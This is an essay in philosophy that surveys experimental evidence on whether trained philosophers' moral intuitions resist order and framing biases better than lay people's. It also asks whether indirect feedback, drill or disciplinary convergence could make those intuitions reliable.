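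Killoren first considers arguments from psychology, such as Singer's. Like Berker, he denies that an emotional origin is enough to discredit an intuition. Many people are horrified by the sight of open-heart surgery but have no intuition that the surgeon is doing wrong. The horror that does come with such an intuition must therefore differ somehow from the horror at surgery, and the difference might matter. More generally, whatever mechanism produces our intuitions will produce verdicts that we find plausible, so we are unlikely to find it producing verdicts that strike us as absurd. As he admits, this is no evidence that the mechanism works, and it leaves us with one less way of finding out if it doesn't.

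Killoren treats evolutionary debunking arguments similarly. Even if they are right about where our intuitions came from, something else might explain both the intuitions and the moral facts, and so keep the two roughly aligned. Nobody has shown that anything does. He concludes that the evolutionary account removes a reason to trust intuitions without giving us a reason to think they do no better than chance.

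The remaining problem is disagreement. McGrath imagines Ann, who thinks abortion abhorrent, and Beth, who thinks it usually permissible. They agree about slavery, cruelty, lying and many other matters, so each has reason to think the other about as likely as herself to be right about hard questions. If each must then give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, it seems both should suspend judgment. Killoren replies that Ann has to weigh the opinions of everyone she regards as an equal, and Beth is only one of them. The general argument from disagreement also depends on the rule that equals' opinions always deserve equal weight, which Killoren rejects.

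Killoren claims only that these arguments fail to show that intuitions do no better than a coin toss, not that intuitions do better. Reflective equilibrium therefore still lacks the guarantee it needs, but it has not been refuted. Doing better than a coin toss would not be enough anyway. Killoren observes that if a coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, it makes sense to bet on heads, but hardly to believe that the next toss will be heads. If intuitions were only that good, the majority of eleven independent judgments would be right about 50.3 percent of the time. A philosopher would need more than 100,000 such judgments for a majority of them to be right three times out of four.

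## Do trained philosophers have better intuitions than other people?

If any kind of indirect feedback improves intuitions, people who have worked in philosophy for decades should have better ones. Nobody can check whether their moral verdicts are true, so experimenters have mostly tested whether irrelevant features, such as the order of the cases, influence philosophers less than other people. Anyone who uses the expertise defence to set aside experiments on lay people has to assume that philosophers are less influenced by such features.

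### Order and wording

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. The participants were professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities, according to Schwitzgebel's 2011 blog post *instability of philosophers judgments*. Some cases were versions of the trolley problem, and others concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills somebody is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Others concerned the difference between snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order affected all three groups about equally.

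In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Antti Kauppinen reports that 54 percent of philosophers rated turning the trolley and pushing the man as equally bad when they read about turning it first, and 73 percent did when they read about pushing first. Pushing seems bad to most people in either order, but those who have just condemned it judge turning the trolley more harshly.

The order of the cases also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect implies that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. About 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after reading the cases in one order and 46 percent after reading them in the other, although everyone had read both cases before answering. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, which uses principles to help correct verdicts about cases. If the order influences the principles too,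 a philosopher may take the fit between principles and verdicts as confirmation when both result from the order of the cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about turning a runaway boxcar onto a side track, and about either pushing a man in front of it or dropping him there with a lever. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). A randomly chosen half were first told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering.

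All participants together rated turning the boxcar 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the study was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups. People told to reflect took about twice as long to answer, but the order influenced them just as much.

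Specialists did no better. Among the professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts equally bad when turning came first, and 56 percent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. There were only about a hundred specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that specialising helps. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no steadier, and neither were those who called themselves experts on it.

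The same people also chose between programmes against a disease or a nuclear accident, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. With the wording "die", 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32 percent with "saved". The figures for the others were 83 and 43 percent. Most of the philosophers said they had heard of this effect, but knowing about it did not reduce it. People's second choices moved towards the answers that the first wording encourages. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that if people were reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the wording should have influenced each person's second choice as much as the first.

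The effect on principles did not reappear. This time, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading about turning first, and 62 percent did after the reverse order. Kauppinen finds this encouraging, but only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to those of the earlier study, which is too few to show whether the first result was a fluke. The study also found a new effect. Among philosophers who had read about the lever, 32 percent said that it is better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about pushing.

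### Personality and point of view

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested whether expertise removes the influence of personality on these judgments. Extraverts, especially warm ones, are more inclined than others to think that we can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Schulz and colleagues measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate, and found that personality still predicted the judgments of people who scored as experts.

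This does not show that the experts' judgments are unreliable. Kauppinen notes that people's politics predict whether they believe in climate change, and that this is no reason to doubt those who do. Warmth might help or hinder people in seeing the truth about free will. But if philosophers had all been learning from the same reliable feedback, we would expect differences due to temperament to shrink with expertise, much as cheerful and gloomy forecasters should come to agree about whether it will rain tomorrow.

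The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who comes upon twenty prisoners facing a firing squad. The captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave this story to 40 undergraduates and to 62 philosophers with doctorates at a conference, and asked whether the traveller was morally obliged to shoot. In some copies the traveller was "you", and in others he was "Jim". Among the undergraduates, 19 percent said that they were obliged to shoot and 53 percent said that Jim was. The difference was reversed among the philosophers, with 36 percent saying that they were obliged and 9 percent saying that Jim was. In a trolley case given to 49 philosophers, 89 percent said that they could permissibly turn the trolley, but only 64 percent said that John could.

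Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers are biased too, only in the opposite direction. Kauppinen takes a more charitable reading from Demaree-Cotton, that philosophers know things about themselves that they do not know about Jim. Tobia and colleagues had anticipated such replies, and said that anyone who makes one has to show that philosophers do think they have, for example, better motives than other people, and that philosophers are right about this.

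A simpler reason for caution is that the finding rests on few responses. If the two groups of philosophers were about the same size, roughly eleven people in one and three in the other said that the traveller had to shoot. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath 2022) reports that a much more powerful experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann has since contradicted the finding. Horvath also discounts a report that the smell of disinfectant sways philosophers' moral judgments, because such studies have generally not proved robust. So some of the evidence against philosophers' intuitions has been poor.

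### Specialists in knowledge and in ethics

In an earlier study in 2016, Horvath and Wiegmann compared lay people's intuitions about knowledge with those of professional epistemologists. They used three cases modelled on the literature, one clear case of knowledge and one clear case of its absence. The groups differed significantly on some of the cases, but in each case both groups' average answers fell on the same side of the scale.

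Philosophical training evidently doesn't give all epistemologists the textbook intuition about fake barns. In this case, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of fake ones, which are only painted fronts. The textbook verdict is generally that she doesn't know it is a barn, since she would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. On average, however, both lay people and epistemologists judged cases of this type to be knowledge, and the epistemologists were fairly polarised. This makes it less likely that philosophers simply absorb their teachers' intuitions, but it also means that they agree with each other less than they think.

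Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) compared lay people and ethicists on five familiar biases, using one moral case for each. The disease problem misled ethicists as well as lay people. But in a trolley-style case, wording the answers in terms of people "killed" or people "saved" did not sway the ethicists. Overall, the ethicists were still open to bias, though they had a slight advantage over lay people in some cases. Horvath remarks that nobody could have predicted which ones. Philosophers therefore cannot assume they are immune to a bias that nobody has tested on people like them.

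Ethicists can also do worse than expected on cases close to their own work. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave some of them the footbridge case with nine people on the track, and 32 percent found it acceptable to push the man. Others first read a version with four extra options, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor. Of these, 49 percent accepted pushing in the longer version, and 55 percent accepted it in the ordinary version that followed. The extra options had a highly significant effect on ethicists and no significant effect on lay people. Kauppinen suggests that the trapdoor works as a decoy, because killing one person looks good next to killing two. He thinks the sensible response to such a complicated case is to refuse to have an intuition about it, and that most ethicists do refuse.

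### More reflective people

Philosophers seem less likely than other people to give tempting but wrong answers to puzzles. Jonathan Livengood and four colleagues found this in a study published in 2010, in which more than 4,000 people took a short test of puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Buckwalter (2016), in *Intuition Fail*, notes that the difference held even after the researchers allowed for people's level of education.

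Training could explain this, but people who distrust their first answers may also be more likely to go into philosophy. Suppose that 30 percent of school leavers solve such a puzzle, and that those who do are three times as likely as the others to become philosophers. Then 56 percent of philosophers would solve it even if their training had no effect. Controlling for education doesn't remove this problem, because a doctorate in philosophy and a doctorate in chemistry may attract different people. Livengood and his colleagues tested each person only once. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same students before and after several years of philosophy, and compare them with students of other subjects over the same period.

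Being reflective may not help with the method of cases anyway, since people can use arithmetic to correct their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem but not to the footbridge case. Horvath cites two studies in which irrelevant factors influenced the intuitions of more reflective people as much as everyone else's. This fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that instructing people to reflect didn't help.

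### What a test of bias can show

People can be prone to bias and still be much more accurate than others. An earlier problem can mislead chess masters, for example, but their judgment is still more reliable than a club player's. According to Horvath, an international master with a typical rating of 2400 would beat an average club player, rated 1800, in about 97 games out of 100 and lose only about one in 176.

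Likewise, suppose philosophers judge a case correctly 90 percent of the time when the cases are presented in one order and 70 percent in the other, while lay people do so 60 percent and 40 percent of the time. The order shifts both groups' accuracy by 20 points, but the philosophers are right far more often.

The tests do put a limit on how accurate philosophers can have been. On the 2012 figures, if turning the trolley and pushing the man are equally bad, 46 percent of the philosophers were wrong when they saw the cases in one order and 27 percent when they saw them in the other. If they are not equally bad, 54 and 73 percent were wrong. So if there is a correct answer and the two groups were about the same size, at least 36 percent of the philosophers got it wrong. They may still have done better than other people, but no experiment could show that without an independent way to find the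 answer.

### Is intuitive expertise a myth?

Horvath, an early supporter of the expertise defence, now concludes that the kind of intuitive expertise it needs is "largely a myth". He distinguishes two forms such expertise could take. Philosophers might be masters, with far better intuitions than other people, as chess masters have about chess. Or they might only be immune, with ordinary intuitions that are less affected by irrelevant factors.

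He cannot test for mastery directly without a way to score answers, so he checks whether philosophers judge very differently from beginners, as masters should. The experiments show no such gap. In a study by Machery, 84 percent of philosophers of language shared Kripke's verdict that "Gödel" does not refer to Schmidt, as did 77 percent of lay people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath adds that philosophers do not treat one another as masters. An amateur chess player defers when a grandmaster says that a move feels wrong, but if students don't share a leading epistemologist's verdict on a case, their disagreement is a problem for the epistemologist.

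The argument from similar verdicts is weaker than it looks, because these cases may be too easy to reveal mastery. If Kripke is right, the lay people could have improved by at most 23 percentage points. A chess test in which beginners found the right move 77 percent of the time wouldn't separate them from grandmasters either. But if lay people already judge the famous cases about as well as philosophers do, philosophers cannot dismiss experiments on lay people by appealing to their own training.

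Horvath's evidence against immunity is stronger, since experimenters can test immunity. He also argues that philosophers lack it because nobody tells them when the order of cases has affected their judgment, they cannot notice it by introspection, and no part of a normal philosophical education aims to prevent it. In the chess study, the previous problem misled masters but not grandmasters, and Horvath infers that immunity may come only as a by-product of very great mastery. That is a lot to conclude from one chess experiment, but if he is right, philosophers have little hope of becoming immune by any shorter route.

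He allows a more modest defence of particular intuitions when philosophers resist a bias in experiments. But in general, he recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, however strong their intuitions are.

### Failing as experts fail

Buckwalter, one of the philosophers who ran the conference study, warns against concluding too much from results like his own. He points out that real experts often fail, and in fairly predictable ways. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but not positions with the pieces scattered at random. In another experiment, people had to find a word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". Those who knew a lot about baseball were less likely to find the answer, "glass", presumably because "plate" made them think of home plate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention that intelligence analysts were even more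 prone than college students to the framing effect in the disease problem.

Buckwalter therefore proposes that philosophers' mistakes may be the kind that experts make. Many of the philosophers at the conference did not work on ethics, for instance, so they may have failed for the same reason that chess masters have trouble remembering randomly placed pieces.

That is a fair criticism of the conference study, and Tobia and colleagues made it themselves. But it doesn't explain why professors of ethics shifted at least as much as other philosophers in 2015, on the best-known case in their own field. Failing where experts fail is also weak evidence of expertise, because beginners fail in many of the same situations. A chess player who overlooks the best move after seeing an earlier problem could be a master or a beginner. We know the masters in the chess study were masters because of the games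 they had won. Buckwalter presents his proposal as a plan for research and says explicitly that it does not show that philosophers are expert intuiters.

### Surveys and seminars

Kauppinen objects to the experiments themselves. A philosopher who answers an online survey reads a story with no theory to test and nothing at stake, and may well want to finish quickly. When Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote about turning the trolley, she wanted to know whether it is always worse to do harm than to allow it. Her readers had that question in mind, and other cases to compare. Kauppinen thinks philosophers show their skill with thought experiments only under such conditions. He also complains that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad each act was, when philosophers want to know whether it is permissible. That complaint does not apply to the experiment with the extra options, in which ethicists said whether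 pushing was acceptable. More of them accepted it if they had read the longer version first.

On his account, survey answers go wrong because the first trolley case draws attention to one of several relevant moral reasons, such as the reason to save more people or the reason not to harm anyone against his will. The reader then gives that reason too much weight in the second case. Firm intuitions, such as the one about pushing, barely move, while weaker ones, such as the one about turning the trolley, move a lot. If this is right, a philosopher can protect herself by comparing many cases side by side and putting little weight on her weak intuitions. Jeff McMahan did something like this when his theory gave a plausible verdict on whether a pedestrian may kill a careful driver who is about to run her over by accident. He did not count this in the theory's favour because most people's intuitions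 about the case are weak.

Kauppinen says that colleagues also help. A philosopher might condemn turning the trolley only because she read about the footbridge first. If other philosophers read the cases in a different order, meeting them would soon correct her. But if most courses teach the cases in the same order, her colleagues will share her mistake.

Kauppinen's view predicts that order and wording should influence philosophers less the more an experiment resembles ordinary philosophical work. An experimenter could test this by having philosophers use the cases to assess a theory. Kauppinen also reports Rini's worry that philosophers who are defending a theory are most likely to be biased in its favour, so more realistic conditions might replace one bias with another.

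He is less helpful on how to establish that philosophers have this skill. He doubts that there is any way to test for it except by using one's own judgment of other people's judgments, and he believes that McMahan and Frances Kamm have it because he has read many of their books. This will probably convince readers who already share their intuitions, but it is no evidence for those who don't. Schwitzgebel and Cushman likewise say that they would not expect Thomson to be swayed much, though they admit that philosophers in general did worse than they had expected.

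### A mistake that Austin caught

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think that both sides generalise too much. They agree with the critics that philosophers' immediate intuitions are probably no more reliable than other people's. But philosophers also examine intuitions and explain some of them away, and particular techniques might protect against particular biases. Egler and Ross argue that we should assess these techniques one at a time, and they give one example of a technique that succeeds.

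A straight stick looks bent in water. A. J. Ayer presented an old argument that since the stick is not bent, the person looking at it must be directly aware of something else that is bent, a "sense-datum". In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), J. L. Austin objected that words such as "appears" and "seems" ordinarily do more than describe how things look. If I say that the church seems to be Gothic, you will assume I am inclined to think that it is. Likewise, a reader told that the stick appears bent to somebody may assume that she is inclined to think it bent, when she may know perfectly well that it is a straight stick.

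Half a century later, Eugen Fischer and colleagues found evidence that Austin was right. They studied a large collection of texts and people's ratings of sentences, and concluded that these words suggest a belief so strongly that readers infer one even where the context rules it out. An old riddle works similarly. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on him. He's my son." Many people are baffled because they assume the surgeon is a man.

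Austin could get feedback of a sort, because anyone can check how English speakers use "seems". His case is a good example of a philosopher discovering that an intuition was misleading without being told whether its conclusion was true. But Egler and Ross chose this example knowing that psychologists had supported Austin. Ayer was also a trained philosopher, as were Bertrand Russell and C. D. Broad, who gave very similar arguments. Austin avoided their mistake because he paid careful attention to ordinary usage, which the others could have done but did not.

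Researchers have since studied how philosophers in general handle such inferences. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, they found that professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing associations that do not fit the context. This is one of the few clear advantages anyone has measured, and it seems to be the skill a reader of Ayer's argument needs. But the philosophers were no less likely than the students to let a word's usual implications distort their understanding of a sentence where those implications don't apply.

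## Is indirect feedback too weak or too slow?

Philosophers would probably have done better in these experiments if indirect feedback had trained their intuitions well. Perhaps they get some indirect feedback, but too little. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether she was right, and she can make hundreds of such forecasts a year. An ethicist who trusts her horror at the footbridge case may learn something relevant this year from an experiment on how muscular force affects moral judgments, and something else three years later, when a colleague points out that her verdict fits badly with another of her beliefs. Neither settles whether the verdict is right, and the colleague may have got the idea from the same experiment.

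Critics can grant that both signals give a philosopher some information. They object that the signals are too few, too noisy, too late and too closely related to one another to noticeably improve anyone's judgment within a working life.

### Counting signals

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how serious this is. Imagine a philosopher who has to choose between two habits of judgment, such as trusting her horror at pushing people and discounting it. One habit produces more right verdicts, but she does not know which. Now and then she gets a signal in favour of one of them, and eventually she adopts the habit that most signals have favoured. Assume that the signals are independent and that each has the same chance, above one half, of favouring the better habit. (The last assumption is generous, since nobody has shown that moral intuitions, which supply many of the signals, do better than chance.)

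If each signal is right 95 percent of the time, a single one makes her 95 percent likely to choose well. If each is right 60 percent of the time, she needs about 65 signals to be as safe, and at 55 percent she needs about 270. These figures come from a standard approximation, in which p is the chance that a signal is right:

signals needed ≈ 2.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The number of signals needed depends most on how far p is from one half. Cutting that distance from 10 percentage points to 5 multiplies the number by about four.

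Suppose she gets one signal a year about which of these two habits is better. If the signals are right 60 percent of the time, she has about a 90 percent chance of having chosen the better habit after a forty-year career. If they are right 55 percent of the time, the chance is about 74 percent. This is slow but not hopeless. With one signal a month that is right 60 percent of the time, she would have a 95 percent chance after five and a half years.

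Independence is a much shakier assumption. Two colleagues may have had the same teacher, and two objections may rest on one experiment. Suppose the signals are still right 60 percent of the time but are correlated at 0.1. This is a weak link: when one signal is right, the chance that another is right rises only from 60 to 64 percent. Yet n signals linked in this way are worth only

n ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1))

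independent ones. Sixty-five of them are worth about nine, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of them is ever worth more than ten. Her chance of choosing the better habit therefore stops rising near 74 percent. After a million signals she would know almost exactly what share of them favoured each habit. But a shared mistake might have pushed that share to the wrong side of one half, and in this model that happens about one time in four.

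So weak signals slow her down, while shared error sets a limit that more time does not remove. A different kind of evidence can raise that limit. Suppose she found a second source that was just as good as the first and had the same links among its own signals, but whose errors were unrelated to the first's. The limit would rise to about 82 percent, and seven such sources would raise it above 95 percent. Once she has heard from many colleagues who think alike, she should look for another way of checking rather than for more colleagues.

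### Answers and explanations

Being told the right answer is not always the best way to learn, though critics tend to assume it is. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people to predict something from several cues, each of which may be only loosely related to it. The Brunswik Society's (2022) bibliography of this research separates outcome feedback, which people may get after each prediction, from cognitive feedback, which they may get after a batch of predictions. Cognitive feedback describes how the person has been judging and how the task works. In an experiment by Adelman (1981), cognitive feedback led to better judgments than outcome feedback when the task description gave no hint of how the cues worked, even when the cues predicted the answer perfectly.

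But cognitive feedback has several parts, and they are not equally useful. In 1989 William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed the research and suggested that the improvement came from information about the task. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this on 133 undergraduates, who predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students came back a week later and predicted again. Before they did, some were told how the cues were actually related to winning, some were told how they themselves had been using the cues, some were told both, and another group received no feedback.

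All the groups that received information about the task did better than the group that received no feedback. Students who received information only about how they made their own judgments did no better than the no-feedback group, and adding this information to the task information brought no further gain. Yet the groups did not differ in how helpful they found their feedback, so a philosopher's impression that she is learning from her feedback is poor evidence that she is.

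These results are discouraging for ethics, because much of the feedback available to moral philosophers is about their own judging. Experiments on order effects or personal force show how people reach verdicts. To give philosophers the kind of feedback that helped the baseball students, someone would have to tell them how an act's features actually relate to whether it is wrong. That would take the sort of finished theory Cummins had in mind.

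But a student who learns that she has relied heavily on, say, batting averages may have no idea whether that was a mistake, while a philosopher who learns that she has relied on muscular force usually has a firm opinion about whether force matters. She can therefore act on the information, which will help her if her opinion is right. She gains much less from learning that she has relied on the agent's intentions, because philosophers disagree about whether intentions matter.

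*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports that when people have to choose a category instead of estimating a number, extra feedback often fails to help and sometimes makes them worse. In its three experiments, extra feedback did help when it enabled people to work out which way a cue pointed. Moral verdicts are usually categories, such as "wrong" or "permissible", but hardly anybody needs feedback to learn which way most moral cues point. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a person's death counts against an act. The verdict in the footbridge case depends instead on how much weight each consideration gets.

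Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 earlier results, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 of a standard deviation on average, so a typical person who received it did better than about 66 percent of those who did not. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism explained this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback becomes less useful as it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves.

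Philosophers get much of their feedback from referees and in seminars, where their reputation is at stake, so feedback could easily worsen their performance too. Nobody has tested whether it does. Kluger and DeNisi could tell that performance had fallen because the original researchers had a way to measure it. An ethics seminar might make its members' judgment worse for years, and they would have no way to measure the decline.

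### Improving without being told

People can get better at some tasks even if nobody tells them whether they are right. In 2010 the psychologists Jiajuan Liu, Zhong-Lin Lu and Barbara Dosher trained people over six days to tell which way a faint striped pattern was tilted. They adjusted the contrast so that some people were right about 85 percent of the time and others about 65 percent. The 85 percent group learned to see fainter patterns with or without feedback, but the 65 percent group improved only with it. In a later experiment they found that people could improve on hard trials without feedback if easier ones were mixed in.

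A plausible explanation is that people can learn from their own answers when most of those answers are correct. Moral philosophers might benefit in the same way. Almost everybody judges cases of gratuitous cruelty correctly, if there are correct answers at all, and practice on such cases might help people recognize cruelty in subtler ones.

This kind of practice probably would not help much with the footbridge case. In the experiment, a hard trial was a fainter version of an easy one, and the same stripes showed the answer in both. But readers of the footbridge case already see clearly that a man will die and five will live, and they disagree about what follows. Perceptual learning is also often narrow, so people who have practised with one tilt may do no better with another.

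Delay is a separate problem from scarcity. In 2003 W. Todd Maddox, Gregory Ashby and Corey Bohil taught people to sort patterns into two categories. For some people, the categories followed a rule that was easy to put into words, while for others they depended on a combination of two features that was very hard to describe. Delaying the feedback by a few seconds made no difference to the first group but made the second group do worse, apparently because more of them fell back on simple rules they could state. John Dunn and colleagues later found that the result depended on details of the procedure, so it is not secure.

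If it does hold up, slow feedback may be better at correcting a philosopher's theories than her intuitions. She can write down a theory and compare it with a result ten years later, but an intuition passes in a moment, and by the time a relevant result arrives she may not remember what struck her or what in the story caused it. This would fit with her still feeling horror at the footbridge case after rejecting every principle that could justify it.

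Weather forecasters wait a day for feedback and still become good at their work, so delay alone can't prevent improvement. They record each prediction and can then check it against the weather. Philosophers could easily record their intuitions too, but that wouldn't give them a way to check whether each one was correct.

### Why don't philosophers practise?

In *Why don’t philosophers do their intuition practice?*, Andow considers four excuses that philosophers might give for never drilling their intuitions.

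Philosophers might say that they get enough practice by reading, teaching and arguing. Andow finds this attitude strange in people who regard intuitions as one of their main sources of evidence, since we would expect them to make improving their intuitions a priority. They might say instead that their work doesn't require much intuitive skill. He agrees that they need not train like Olympic swimmers, but that is no reason to do no training at all. They might also say that formal practice would help too little to be worth the trouble. He doesn't accept this, at least from people who believe that ordinary philosophical training, which includes no such practice, has noticeably improved their intuitions. Finally, they might have better things to do with the time, but then they should be able to say what is more valuable.

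All four excuses imply that practice would be good if time were unlimited. Andow suspects that most philosophers would not accept this, because they find the whole idea bizarre. He suggests that they may, at some level, want intuitions that philosophy has not altered. When first-year students give strange answers about a case, their teachers usually think the students have misunderstood it or noticed the wrong details, and rarely that their intuitions are faulty. Likewise, Andow expects that when somebody proposes replacing philosophers' intuitions with survey results, philosophers will worry mainly that the surveys will not reach people's real intuitions, and few will worry that ordinary people's intuitions are bad.

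Philosophers who think this way have no reason to practice, but they also can't claim that training has improved their intuitions. Andow concludes that they have to choose. He does not claim to have shown which explanation is correct, and he mentions others, including that philosophers secretly think intuitions have no value as evidence.

The simplest explanation is still that drill without answers would not work. In reply to the third excuse, Andow argues that formal training beats informal training in most fields, so anyone who expects philosophy to be different must explain why. The lack of answers seems to be a good explanation. The perceptual experiments suggest that drill without answers can work for cases people already judge well, but philosophers would not want to practise those cases.

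This means philosophers need not drill themselves on cases, but it does not help the expertise defence. If judging case after case does not improve intuitions when nobody knows the answers, the cases philosophers come across while reading and teaching should not improve them much either. Any improvement must come from the signals that accompany the cases, such as a colleague's objection or an experimenter's result.

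Philosophers could still practise the parts of moral judgment whose answers can be checked. An ethicist who writes about medicine could predict how patients will feel about a decision others made for them, and then ask the patients. She would soon find out whether she was good at this. She would not learn how much the patients' feelings should count, but many moral verdicts also depend on what those feelings are.

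### Learning over several lifetimes

Feedback that is too slow to help a philosopher within one career may still help the discipline. If philosophers get one signal a year and each is right 60 percent of the time, the combined signals take about 65 years to become 95 percent reliable, which is less than two careers. If each is right 55 percent of the time, it takes about 270 years. The discipline can still benefit from evidence gathered over that long if its members record it and pass it on. Students today don't have to rediscover Gettier's objection, and they can read sixty years of replies to it in a few months.

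Shared error is no less serious when the learner is a discipline. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, reports a finding by David Estlund that a group in which some people follow opinion leaders behaves like a smaller group of independent thinkers. She doubts that philosophers just follow leaders, since journals want original work. But she also cites G. A. Cohen's observation about the distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Most of his contemporaries who had studied at Oxford believed in the distinction, as he did, while most who had studied at Harvard did not.

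If the question has an answer, one of these groups was mostly wrong, and its members would still have found plenty of support among the people they talked to every day. A discipline with both Oxford and Harvard is better off than one with only Oxford, for the same reason that a second source of signals raises the limit. But the two schools have to pay attention to each other, because if each reads mainly its own authors, the discipline won't correct either school's errors.

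This suggests a rough test of whether the problem is weak signals or shared error. If the signals are merely weak, philosophers should slowly come to agree as evidence accumulates. If shared error is the main problem, more work should change little, and disagreement should persist between groups whose members agree among themselves. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports that the output of professional philosophy has long been growing without convergence on its big questions. That pattern fits shared error better, although the questions may also just be very hard.

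### Have philosophers converged?

The most careful case that philosophy has made limited progress is Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth", without claiming that this is the only measure, and argues that philosophers have achieved much less of it on their big questions than scientists have on theirs. One of his comparisons uses two old lists of problems. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900 and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and they have come close on almost none.

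Chalmers also uses the PhilPapers Survey, which he and David Bourget ran in 2009. They sent thirty multiple-choice questions to roughly 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in the English-speaking world, and about 47 percent replied. Only the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it got more than 80 percent support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular view got less than 60 percent.

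The figures for ethical theory are the most striking:

| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 26% |
| Consequentialism | 24% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% |
| Other answers | 32% |

If two philosophers are picked at random from those who chose one of the three theories, the chance that they chose the same one is about 34 percent. It would have been 33 percent if everyone had chosen at random. If exactly one of the three theories is correct, at least 62 percent of those who chose one are mistaken.

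Philosophers agree considerably more about cases. In the same survey, 68 percent said one should turn the trolley and 8 percent said one should not. In Bourget and Chalmers's larger 2020 version, 56 percent said one should not push the man off the footbridge and 22 percent said one should. This agreement matters for the method of cases, which relies on such verdicts to decide between theories. The results also suggest that agreement about cases does not lead to agreement about theories, perhaps because each theory can accommodate the popular verdicts or explain them away.

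Comparing the two surveys also shows how much philosophers' answers changed over eleven years. Among comparable departments, the largest shift on any answer was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were smaller than 2 points. One exception was the trolley problem, where the minority view, that one should not turn the trolley, gained 5.9 points on the survey's measure, so these philosophers moved away from agreement.

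Much of the difference between how departments changed and how individuals changed seems to come from younger philosophers, who had not taken part in the 2009 survey. We would expect roughly this if the discipline learns by replacing its members, with students starting from a better place than their teachers did, but also if fashions changed. Eleven years is very short for signals that might take centuries to appear, and Chalmers says that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1909 and 1809.

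He does find convergence on smaller questions, especially on negative claims. Nearly all philosophers accept that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. When he asked philosophers online for arguments that almost everyone in the profession accepts, the suggestions included the argument against simple versions of utilitarianism in which a surgeon kills one patient for his organs. Philosophers seem to have learned something from the intuition about this case, or at least to have changed what they are willing to defend.

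Instead of giving up, some utilitarians adopted a two-level version of their theory, in which people should normally follow ordinary moral rules and calculate consequences only on special occasions. Chalmers thinks this is typical, because philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without much embarrassment, and philosophers who dislike a conclusion work backwards until they find it. Both sides learn what they have to say to keep their view, and the crude versions disappear. But they learn mostly about theories, and can go on disagreeing about which intuitions to trust.

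### What agreement and disagreement show

Some philosophers conclude from the lack of convergence that no philosopher's judgment is justified. As *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* describes their argument, the best explanation for this lack is that some, perhaps most, of the people involved are unreliable, and nobody can tell who the reliable ones are.

Given the figures above, the first part of the argument is fairly convincing for ethical theory, but it is less clear that the argument tells us anything about individuals. Chalmers, like Bach, thinks some people may know an answer that their community does not. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, similarly warn against confusing whether philosophers have made progress with whether we can tell that they have. Like Bach's reply, these points are little help to someone who wants to know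 whose intuitions to rely on.

Ethicists might also disagree because there are no objective moral truths for their intuitions to get right, a view with which Chalmers has some sympathy. He remarks that we should not expect opinions to converge without an objective truth to attract them. If so, ethicists' disagreement would not be evidence that their feedback was too weak.

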